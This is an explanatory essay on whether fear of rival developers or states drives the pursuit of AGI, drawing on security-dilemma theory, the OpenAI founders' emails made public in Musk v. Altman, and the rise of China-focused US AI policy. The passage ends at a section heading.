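# Fear of rivals as a driver of the pursuit of AGI and superintelligence

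## What would it mean for fear of a rival to drive the pursuit of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, say they are trying to build one or both. Their leaders often say they are hurrying because someone worse will get there first if they hold back. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states such as China do.

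Rival fear is the belief that a competitor who gets stronger AI first could outthink and dominate everyone else. The race narrative is the public form of that belief, the claim that two or more parties are racing to AGI and that losing would be disastrous. A person can have the fear without ever mentioning it, or repeat the narrative without being afraid.

### What the rivals are supposed to be racing towards

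The term AGI first appeared in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it there for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can do its work in "any phase of industrial or military operations". Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with the term in 2001 as the title for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military".

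Researchers still disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57% on that scale. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets a much higher standard, requiring a system to be at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that no test settles the question. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and in the same briefing called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, as Musser describes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

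People who fear a rival's AGI fear that the rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 term for a lead big enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". AGI alone need not bring such a lead. If Brockman is right that AGI has arrived, it has done so without OpenAI taking over the world. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's phrase; Amodei, for example, writes of "robust military superiority". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the race might be to build some system other than AGI, so long as it is powerful enough to give its owner that kind of lead.

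### Why a smarter rival is more frightening than a better-armed one

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that the direct use of AI in weapons is not the main worry, because a country with slightly worse drones than its neighbour can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. Intelligence is also needed to design weapons, plan campaigns, run factories and work out what the other side will accept in a negotiation. A rival with much better AI might therefore be ahead in all of these areas at once, including some that nobody had thought to defend. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps similarly describes AGI as an engine of prediction and planning that could model an adversary's intentions and support decisions in logistics, deterrence and diplomacy.

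Machine intelligence is also easy to copy. Gubrud observed that people, more than materials, limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War, because engineers get tired, make mistakes and take twenty years to educate. If a machine could do an engineer's work, a company or a state could make copies of it as fast as it could build the hardware.

The most distinctive fear is of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research, producing better AI systems that do the research faster still. Shulman and Armstrong argued that a rival only a few months behind could then be many technological generations behind. As a hypothetical example, if such systems did ten years of military research in six months, a country six months behind would face an arsenal ten years ahead of its own. By comparison, the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952,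 1960 and 1964, and years-long leads did not let any of them disarm the others.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the steps by which racing advocates expect to get from there to domination. AGI would automate most or all labour, large numbers of AGI systems would speed up the economy and technology, and the resulting lead would turn into military superiority. The last step is the most doubtful. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a state able to destroy a few of an attacker's cities stays dangerous to invade, however intelligent the attacker's AI is. Such a state can use decoys, randomise its procedures, disconnect its systems from networks or smuggle a bomb into the attacker's country, and the attacker can never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions.

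Fearon may well be right about this, but the question here is whether fear of a rival drives behaviour, and it could do so even if the fear were mistaken. Gubrud wrote about weapons built with molecular machinery, though he thought most of his argument also applied to advanced AI. He found it implausible that any nation would ever gain a large enough lead to disarm the others, but he called rivals' fear of such a lead "ultimately the most compelling reason to expect a nanotechnic arms race".

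This kind of fear can reinforce itself even when both sides want only safety. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?*. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbour feels less safe and arms in turn, and both end up worse off. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, stresses that good intentions do not solve the problem, because no state can guarantee that it will still be peaceful in ten years. Kreps thinks AI makes the dilemma worse. States can count a rival's missile silos by satellite, but they have to guess at its progress in AI, which takes place in code, datasets and private computing clusters.

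This reasoning doesn't apply to technology in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* remarks that no part of American car policy is based on winning a "car race" with China. AI looks like a race only to someone who already believes something like the story above, for instance that a short lead could grow into an enormous one.

### Three claims that often travel together

"Fear of rivals drives AI" can mean at least three things. It can mean that developers build AI because they fear rivals. It can also mean that this fear reduces safety work (the research, testing, safeguards and release decisions meant to prevent serious harm), or that leaders' talk of a race changes when companies train and release models.

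Even careful writers shift between these meanings of "race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first describe racing as investing heavily and "deprioritizing concerns about safety" in order to be first, which makes the loss of safety part of the definition. A few pages later they define it by motive alone. An essay in Lawfare blames a way of talking, the race framework, for rewarding speed over caution. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on Cambridge essayists who go further and warn that the framing can become self-fulfilling whether or not it is accurate. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) had already treated the risks of the narrative separately from those of an actual race.

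Fear of a rival can lead someone to start an AI company without making that company cut safety work or move faster. Suppose the founder of a company called Alder starts it because she dreads what a careless competitor, Birch, would do with superintelligence. Her fear makes her spend more on safety than she otherwise would. Alder can't train its next model until its chips arrive, so nothing anyone says can change the date.

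Suppose instead that she founded Alder to get rich. Birch announces a stronger model, and Alder's board, fearing a world run by Birch, moves half the safety testers to other work. The data centre still opens in June, and the model is still released that month. In this case, fear of a rival has reduced safety work at a company founded out of greed, but it has not changed the timeline.

Or suppose that nobody at Alder is afraid of Birch and the testers stay where they are, but the chief executive tells legislators that losing to Birch would be a national disaster. The frightened legislators approve a power station quickly, so the data centre opens a year early and the model arrives a year early too. Talk of a race has changed the timeline, even though nobody at Alder was afraid.

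Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others. For example, we can infer little from a founder's anxious email about how many weeks of testing a model got ten years later. Ordinary competition also makes the evidence harder to interpret, since a company that shortens its testing to launch before a competitor may fear only lost sales.

### Other reasons to build AGI

Profit is the obvious alternative to fear as a motive for pursuing AGI. Musser writes that the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment, and a company can want a share of that money without fearing domination.

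Scientific ambition drove some researchers to pursue AGI before there was much money in it. Goertzel and a few others took up the goal when the field was in a slump and, as he told Musser, "people thought you were a nutcase" for talking about real thinking machines. Prestige matters to states as well as to people. Arms Control Wonk (2011) summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's work on why states build nuclear weapons. He counted the weapons' value as symbols of modernity and national identity among the causes, along with domestic politics and struggles inside bureaucracies.

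People may also pursue AGI for its expected benefits. Burnell and colleagues open their paper by citing faster scientific discovery and higher productivity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, grant that well-behaved AGI might cure diseases and counteract ageing, and that it is better to have such benefits sooner. Someone who cared only about these benefits would have a reason to hurry even without a rival.

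The belief that AGI is inevitable works a little differently from the other motives, because it is not a wish for anything. It makes building AGI easier to justify morally, and it can accompany any of the other motives. If somebody will build AGI whatever I do, then my staying out protects no one, and I may as well collect the profits or the prize, or make sure that the builder is not my enemy.

A company's actions do not easily reveal its motive, because a company that wants money and one that fears a rival both buy chips, hire researchers and release models quickly. Jervis found the same difficulty in the Cold War, when the same hostile acts could come from "the hope for gain or the fear of loss". Statements are of limited help too, because those who voice the fear can benefit from it. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the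 AI data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of such a race serves the companies that promote it. That is a good reason to give the advertisement less weight as evidence of fear, though it does not show that Wang was insincere.

The motives also feed into one another. Jervis gives the example of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev wanted them there partly to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which looks like aggression. But he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which looks like fear. An AI company can likewise want revenue to buy chips, chips to stay ahead of a rival, and the lead to protect its revenue. The motive an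 observer identifies therefore depends on how far back they trace the reasons. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* raises a related objection to Sagan, that security worries shape the domestic politics and norms he offers as alternative explanations.

### Evidence that could separate fear from the rest

Private letters and minutes are one place to look for evidence that fear is the motive, because nobody wrote them for voters or investors. Jervis sends scholars to the archives for this reason. The nearest equivalent in AI is the emails of OpenAI's founders. Private statements aren't always candid, since a founder writing to a possible backer is also trying to win support. A sincere fear can also be politically useful. Stalin's correspondence with his foreign minister in 1945 shows real suspicion of the West, and Jervis adds that Stalin also needed foreign enemies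 to justify absolute power at home.

How a developer responds when its rival falls behind is probably more telling. Gubrud wrote that a compelling threat motivated the American atomic bomb project "in its early stages". Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project still tested a bomb in July. Fear of a German bomb can explain why the project started but not why it continued in its last months, when the war with Japan and the prospect of a Soviet rival supplied other reasons. An AI developer that slowed down when its feared competitor stumbled would give good evidence that fear had been driving it. If it kept its pace and named a new competitor, the question would remain open, because the new threat might be real and because a developer that believes in the intelligence explosion may feel unsafe however large its lead.

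How much a developer will spend for speed is also evidence of its motive. Gubrud expected the cost of a new technology to rise steeply the earlier a country wanted it, and thought that without a compelling threat the research would have to justify itself through immediate payoffs. Spending far beyond any plausible return would then suggest fear, but it would also fit investors betting on a huge future market. A better test is whether a developer would accept a slowdown that bound everyone. In the payoff table that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the case for racing, both sides do better if neither races than if both do. A developer moved by fear should therefore welcome a deal that it could verify, while one moved by profit or glory would have much less reason to. Refusal is weaker evidence than acceptance, since Jervis allows for states so insecure that no reassurance would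 satisfy them.

The last kind of evidence is a comparison with what would have happened without fear of a rival. Sagan argues that security cannot be the whole explanation for nuclear weapons, citing countries such as Ukraine and Egypt, which are in dangerous regions but either never sought the bomb or stopped seeking it. The AGI researchers of the 1990s are the opposite case. They pursued AGI with little money and almost no race, so ambition can be enough to start the work, though it did not attract the money for anything like today's data centres. Testing a claim about timelines requires an estimate of when a model would have appeared without that fear, given the chips, electricity and methods available.

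A test that removes one motive at a time can also make each motive seem unimportant, even if each is strong enough to drive the pursuit of AGI alone. Jervis notes that the Cold War may have had several causes, any one of which would have produced intense hostility without the others. If the same is true of AGI, removing the fear would change very little because the profit motive would sustain the work, and removing the profit motive might change less than expected because frightened governments could fund the work instead.

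## Were the leading AI companies founded out of fear of a rival?

The best private evidence about why people start AGI companies comes from a lawsuit over OpenAI, which began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders included Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, the engineer Greg Brockman, and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who left Google to join. Musk quit the board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing the others of betraying the nonprofit mission. The dispute made years of the founders' messages public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges them by date. The rival in most of them is DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014.

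### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn start-up pay.

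This reasoning depends at least as much on the belief that nobody can stop AI as on fear of Google. Without that belief, Altman could have answered a dangerous Google project by campaigning for limits on everybody. He already had a letter about regulation, but in June he told Musk that it should wait until the laboratory was under way. Musk replied "Agree on all" to the same email, which appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives* and sets out a plan to build the first general AI, use it for "individual empowerment", and let five people decide the hard cases.

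Musk was more explicit about domination. In November 2015 he proposed naming the new laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) reports his testimony, a decade later, that OpenAI exists because Google's Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk seems to have feared both that Google would use AI to rule people and, as this testimony indicates, that it would be careless about what AI did to them.

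The rival's budget also set the size of OpenAI's public pledge. Brockman had drafted an announcement around $100 million, and Musk told him they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI received far less. Tax returns summarised by The Verge list about $13 million in revenue for 2016 and $33 million for 2017, and Roytburg puts Musk's total gifts at $38 million or more. The gap does not prove that Musk was insincere, since a laboratory with 52 employees could hardly have spent a billion dollars quickly. But the $1 billion figure is evidence of how he wanted OpenAI to look beside Google, and only weak evidence of how much he would pay to stop Google.

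### DeepMind and the price of researchers

On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers" to kill the project. He asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each member to promise to ignore other offers.

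A few weeks later, Hassabis wrote to Musk, objecting that releasing AI openly would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though sharing everything was the right policy for now, at least for recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup". The exchange, also in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, shows that the founders privately expected to give up some of the openness that was publicly supposed to remedy one company's control of AI.

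The link between fear and spending is unusually clear in February 2016. On the 19th Musk estimated that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. He said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and urged his colleagues to redouble their recruiting. Sutskever, who was calmer, replied that the field still lacked key ideas. After Brockman asked for guidance on salaries, Musk told him on the 22nd to go higher. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". On the 25th (the date given in The Tech Emails Files), Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, citing salaries in the field and the speed at which Musk wanted to grow. Musk agreed.

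The budget grew less than a week after an estimate of DeepMind's chances. Some of the increase would have happened without any fear of domination. Brockman had told Musk that Google was paying the researcher Ian Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year, and that Facebook was paying another candidate $800,000. Any employer who wanted those people would have had to raise its offers. The fear probably added Musk's willingness to do "whatever it takes". His alarm is also harder to interpret because his rule about overestimating competitors would make him sound more frightened than his evidence warranted.

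### An AGI dictatorship, at Google or at OpenAI

By December 2016 Musk was telling associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that the nonprofit might have been "the wrong move" because it lacked urgency and DeepMind was moving very fast. The following summer Sutskever gave a technical reason to change the nonprofit's structure. Researchers had learned to run one large experiment across hundreds of processors at once, so the smallest competitive computing cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and he thought AGI might take less than $10 billion in hardware. The founders began to plan a for-profit company.

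China also came up in 2017, the year OpenAI pitched US officials about it. That July, Musk forwarded an article on Beijing's AI plans, commenting that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work and that this was "maybe another reason to change course". He and Brockman had already discussed dropping the nonprofit structure, so China can only have reinforced the decision.

The for-profit plan stalled over who would control the new company. Musk wanted more than half the equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator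 himself. Musk ended the negotiations nine minutes later, according to the timestamps in the *OpenAI Email Archives*. He told them to start something of their own or stay with the nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed themselves.

This email is probably the strongest evidence that some of the founders meant what they said about concentrated power. Sutskever and Brockman risked losing their largest donor, and with him their best chance of catching Google, for a principle they had first applied to Google. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions and kept them from challenging Musk's terms earlier. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

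Musk's conduct is harder to interpret. In August his money manager had withheld the usual quarterly gift of $5 million to OpenAI, and Musk told him to keep withholding it, according to The Verge. If Musk wanted only to stop DeepMind, he had a reason to keep funding the one laboratory set up to oppose it, whoever was in charge. But he may have believed that OpenAI would lose unless he ran it. He had also written that his control would quickly shrink to about a quarter of the influence on a sixteen-member board.

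### Falling behind Google

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Within the hour Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research, and Musk agreed that nothing else could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI instead. He also warned that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", which doesn't fit well with the rest of the correspondence.

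Musk left the board in February. According to The Verge, he also planned to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla, which would have weakened the laboratory he had founded as a counterweight. He may have thought Tesla was now the better counterweight, or he may just as easily have wanted good researchers for Tesla. In the same conversation, Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI, begged him to find a way to "slow Demis down", whereas almost everywhere else in these messages the response to a frightening rival is to go faster. Musk doubted that he could slow him down.

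OpenAI did put one limit on its own racing. The draft Charter that Altman sent Musk in April 2018 promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. This is the promise one would expect from founders who only feared a bad winner, rather than wanting to win themselves. But it committed OpenAI to little at the time, because OpenAI would judge which projects qualified, and the most likely candidate was DeepMind, which OpenAI's founders had described as a possible dictatorship.

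Musk kept up the pressure from outside OpenAI. In December 2018 he put its chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google at 0%, "not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Altman was already designing a new structure, and in March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. OpenAI explained that it expected to need many billions of dollars and had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. In October 2020, when Musk complained about Microsoft's exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3, Altman replied that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them.

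So the wish to keep up with Google explains much of why a charity took on investors. But not everyone involved was necessarily afraid. The investors may have cared only about the return, and from then on the staff had a financial stake too.

### The trial in 2026

*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Brockman testified that in OpenAI's early years Musk had talked about Hassabis "many, many times" and was "very consistent and fixated" on him. At one dinner about AI, the first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* recounts this testimony and a 2016 email in which Musk compared DeepMind to a team in the Super Bowl and OpenAI to one in the "Puppy Bowl". Brockman was a defendant and had an interest in making Musk look obsessive, but Musk's own emails support his account.

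Musk told the jury that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) also reports testimony from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert at $5,000 an hour. Russell said that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage over the others. This is the central premise behind the fear of rivals, but his testimony is not evidence of what the founders believed in 2015. Russell also said that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. If he is right, founding another competitor may have added to the danger that OpenAI's founders wanted to reduce.

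Google did lead the field. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes him explaining that Microsoft followed DeepMind's work because it wanted a share in breakthroughs such as better translation. Nadella was looking at the same rival as Musk, but he described an ordinary business interest.

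On 18 May, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict form did not address the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), so the court never decided who had been telling the truth. Musk said he would appeal. Even a ruling on the merits would have concerned whether OpenAI had broken a promise to a donor, not why its founders had wanted to build AGI.

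### Reasons to distrust the emails

Nando de Freitas, a senior researcher who reported to Hassabis at DeepMind, called most of what the emails said about the company "absolute rubbish". "We were simply scientists, figuring out intelligence", he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He added that DeepMind had opened its laboratories to Musk and the others, and that they had abused its openness. De Freitas is hardly neutral about his old employer, but the emails contain very little evidence against his account. Musk attributed a philosophy of world rule to DeepMind without citing anything that anyone there had said or done. The founders could have been sincere in their fear and still wrong about Hassabis. Even good proof of his intentions might not have reassured them, since Google owned the company and could replace him.

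The litigants also chose which messages the public would see. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) describes OpenAI's first selection, published in March 2024 to answer Musk's suit. OpenAI (2024) added more that December in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Its copy of Musk's "0%" email redacts the name of the man who Musk said held humanity's future in his hands, but the trial exhibit gives the name as "Demis".

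Both sides in the lawsuit had reason to cite fear of DeepMind. Musk presented himself as the defender of a safety mission, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had restructured because it had to compete with DeepMind. The messages chosen as evidence may therefore exaggerate how much the founders thought about their rival. But the founders wrote them years before anyone sued, so the lawyers could not have invented the fear. Some important conversations are also missing from the record. Musk answered Zilis's plea about Hassabis by suggesting a phone call, and Altman told Musk in 2018 that he preferred not to discuss fundraising by email.

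Altman's messages to Musk need to be read with particular care, because Musk was rich and Altman knew what he feared. In 2018, Zilis named Altman as a source of rumours about Hassabis. In March 2019, just before OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, Altman told Musk that he had "some mild Demis updates to share". The emails are consistent with Altman being as worried as Musk was, but also with his having noticed that Musk always wanted to hear about Hassabis.

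Other motives are visible in the same documents:

- Brockman kept a journal in which he worried that creating a for-profit without Musk would be "morally bankrupt", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. His stake in that for-profit has since grown to nearly $30 billion.
- Altman wrote in August 2018 that he wasn't "doing this for the money" and would probably take no equity. He might want some, he added, if OpenAI ended up building something valuable that wasn't AGI.
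- OpenAI says Musk told the others on a call that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Altman testified that Musk wanted his control of OpenAI to pass to his children when he died, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports. Both claims come from Musk's opponents.
- Sutskever compared a computer too slow for AGI to a particle accelerator too small to reveal how the universe works. That is how a scientist talks about an instrument he wants.

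One undated note in the court file combines several of these motives. Its writer mentions "race dynamics vs Demis" and the need to "get there first", then reflects that "being the Kings of AI is not so bad". PC Gamer attributes the note to Altman, but its authorship is uncertain. The writer was both worried about a rival and attracted by power, and may not have known which motive was stronger.

Fear of Google seems to have been nearly essential to OpenAI's founding, mainly because it brought in Musk's money and his help with recruiting. A reader commenting on the *OpenAI Email Archives* argues that OpenAI would not have launched without Musk, and that he backed it because he was afraid of Page controlling a successful Google AGI. That seems right about the laboratory that opened in December 2015, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever might have pursued AGI even if Google had never bought DeepMind.

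### DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI

No court has published comparable founding letters for the other three companies, so the comparison rests mostly on public statements by their founders and colleagues.

DeepMind is the clearest case of a leading AI company that was not founded out of fear of a rival. It had hardly any rivals when it started in 2010. Its founders said they wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems, which fits de Freitas's account. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* likewise describes Hassabis as focused on curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. His co-founder Shane Legg had been thinking about AGI since at least 2001. The founding date is stronger evidence than these accounts, which are all friendly or second-hand.

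Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as a company for AI safety research. Axios writes that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, promotes it as a safer version of what came before. This implies that other developers are less safe, so it does involve a kind of fear of rivals. But the fear is mainly that a careless developer will cause a disaster, and a safer company could help prevent that without being first, for example by publishing methods that others adopt. Anthropic's founding story therefore supports the idea of a race for domination less than Musk's emails do.

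Musk started xAI in March 2023 and said its purpose was to understand the universe, but his private messages from those months are about OpenAI. In February he told Altman that "the fate of civilization is at stake", in an exchange published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026). In May he texted that he was concerned Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI" through its deal with OpenAI. He had earlier had the same fear about Google. OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, gave the jury a different explanation, "sour grapes" over a lost power struggle. Musk could have both resented OpenAI's success and feared what its owners would do with it.

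### Did the challengers become the next feared rivals?

OpenAI was founded out of fear that one company would control AGI. Within eight years, a co-founder was accusing it of handing that control to Microsoft and was building a competitor. A reader who commented on the *OpenAI Email Archives* adds that DeepMind had no real competition until OpenAI dramatically intensified the race. This is a security dilemma among a few companies, in which a laboratory built for protection gave others a reason to build their own.

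For xAI the answer is mixed. Judge Gonzalez Rogers remarked that a number of people probably did not want "to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands", and that he was creating a company in the same field despite the dangers he described. In 2023 OpenAI's Mira Murati was worried about losing researchers "to Demis or Elon". But xAI has since lost staff itself, which gives rivals less reason to fear it. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 of its researchers and engineers have left since SpaceX, which Musk also runs, acquired it in February 2026. All of its co-founders except Musk have also left.

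Anthropic has become a competitor that others want to beat, and Axios describes it and OpenAI as caught up in "an arms race for market share". But there is little public evidence that rivals fear being ruled by Anthropic, rather than losing customers to it. DeepMind became the most feared company, though it was not founded out of fear of a rival. Google has since made Hassabis chairman of DeepMind, according to The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?*, so he no longer runs the laboratory that others feared would make him a dictator.

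OpenAI is also a rare example of a developer that believed it had prevented the outcome it feared, and it did not slow down. In February 2023 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had "ensured that neither google nor anyone else" was on a path to unilateral control over AGI. If preventing that had been its whole purpose, OpenAI could have eased off, but it released its next major model, GPT-4, a month later. OpenAI may have needed to keep up to preserve that balance. But a message in the trial documents, reproduced by Internal Tech Emails and evidently written inside OpenAI about two and a half years after GPT-3, suggests that its leaders had begun to think like incumbents. The writer wanted to release a model before the start-up Stability did, partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". By December 2024 OpenAI was describing the contest in national terms, writing that it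 was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI".

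## How did fear of China enter US policy on AGI, and what did it change?

American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, according to Transformer. That July, China's State Council published a New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

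The plan's goal for 2030 was to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center", with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, not to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who quotes the passage in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, thinks the numbers suggest "normal industrial growth ambitions". The first alarm in Washington was therefore about China's general industrial and military strength rather than superintelligence.

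Also in 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer retells, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He said that OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up with it. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

Altman's warning doesn't fit well with the founders' emails from that year, in which they wrote far more about DeepMind than about China. He may have believed what he told the officials, but he talked about a Chinese rival to people whose job was to worry about China, and about Google to Musk, who worried about Google.

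### Facebook, the Pentagon and the 2021 commission

Other technology companies cited competition with China to argue against regulation in Washington. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which concerned the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that his notes also included a prepared answer on antitrust, which was that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Two years earlier Zuckerberg had jogged around Tiananmen Square in an effort to court the Chinese government.

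Defence contractors wanted the government to spend more on AI. Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Some of that growth would surely have come without the warnings, because generals could see AI's uses themselves. Wang and Karp were also talking about AI's use in war, and their arguments did not depend on AGI.

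The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported in 2021 that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money, closer ties between the military and commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. These proposals were for long-term competition with China, whether or not anyone built AGI. But the commission also employed people who had thought about more extreme outcomes, including Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

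By then, the press had long described AI as a race. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for a "competition" frame. This included any description of AI as a contest between governments or companies, from "arms race" to "battle for talent". They recorded whether each writer used the frame to explain events, used it to urge a change, or criticised it.

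The number of articles using the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan. Most of these articles used the frame to explain events. The Americans most often associated with using it to call for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department.

In a second study, CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four frames: competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. Outlets for general readers had converged on it, while specialist foreign-policy outlets became more varied in their framing. More than 95% of the articles used none of the four frames, and many were ordinary financial reporting.

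These counts show that journalists and officials were used to thinking of AI as a contest before ChatGPT made AGI seem close to many of them. The counts don't isolate fear of China, let alone fear of Chinese AGI, because an article about two American companies bidding for the same engineers would also count as competition.

### Was AGI behind the chip controls?

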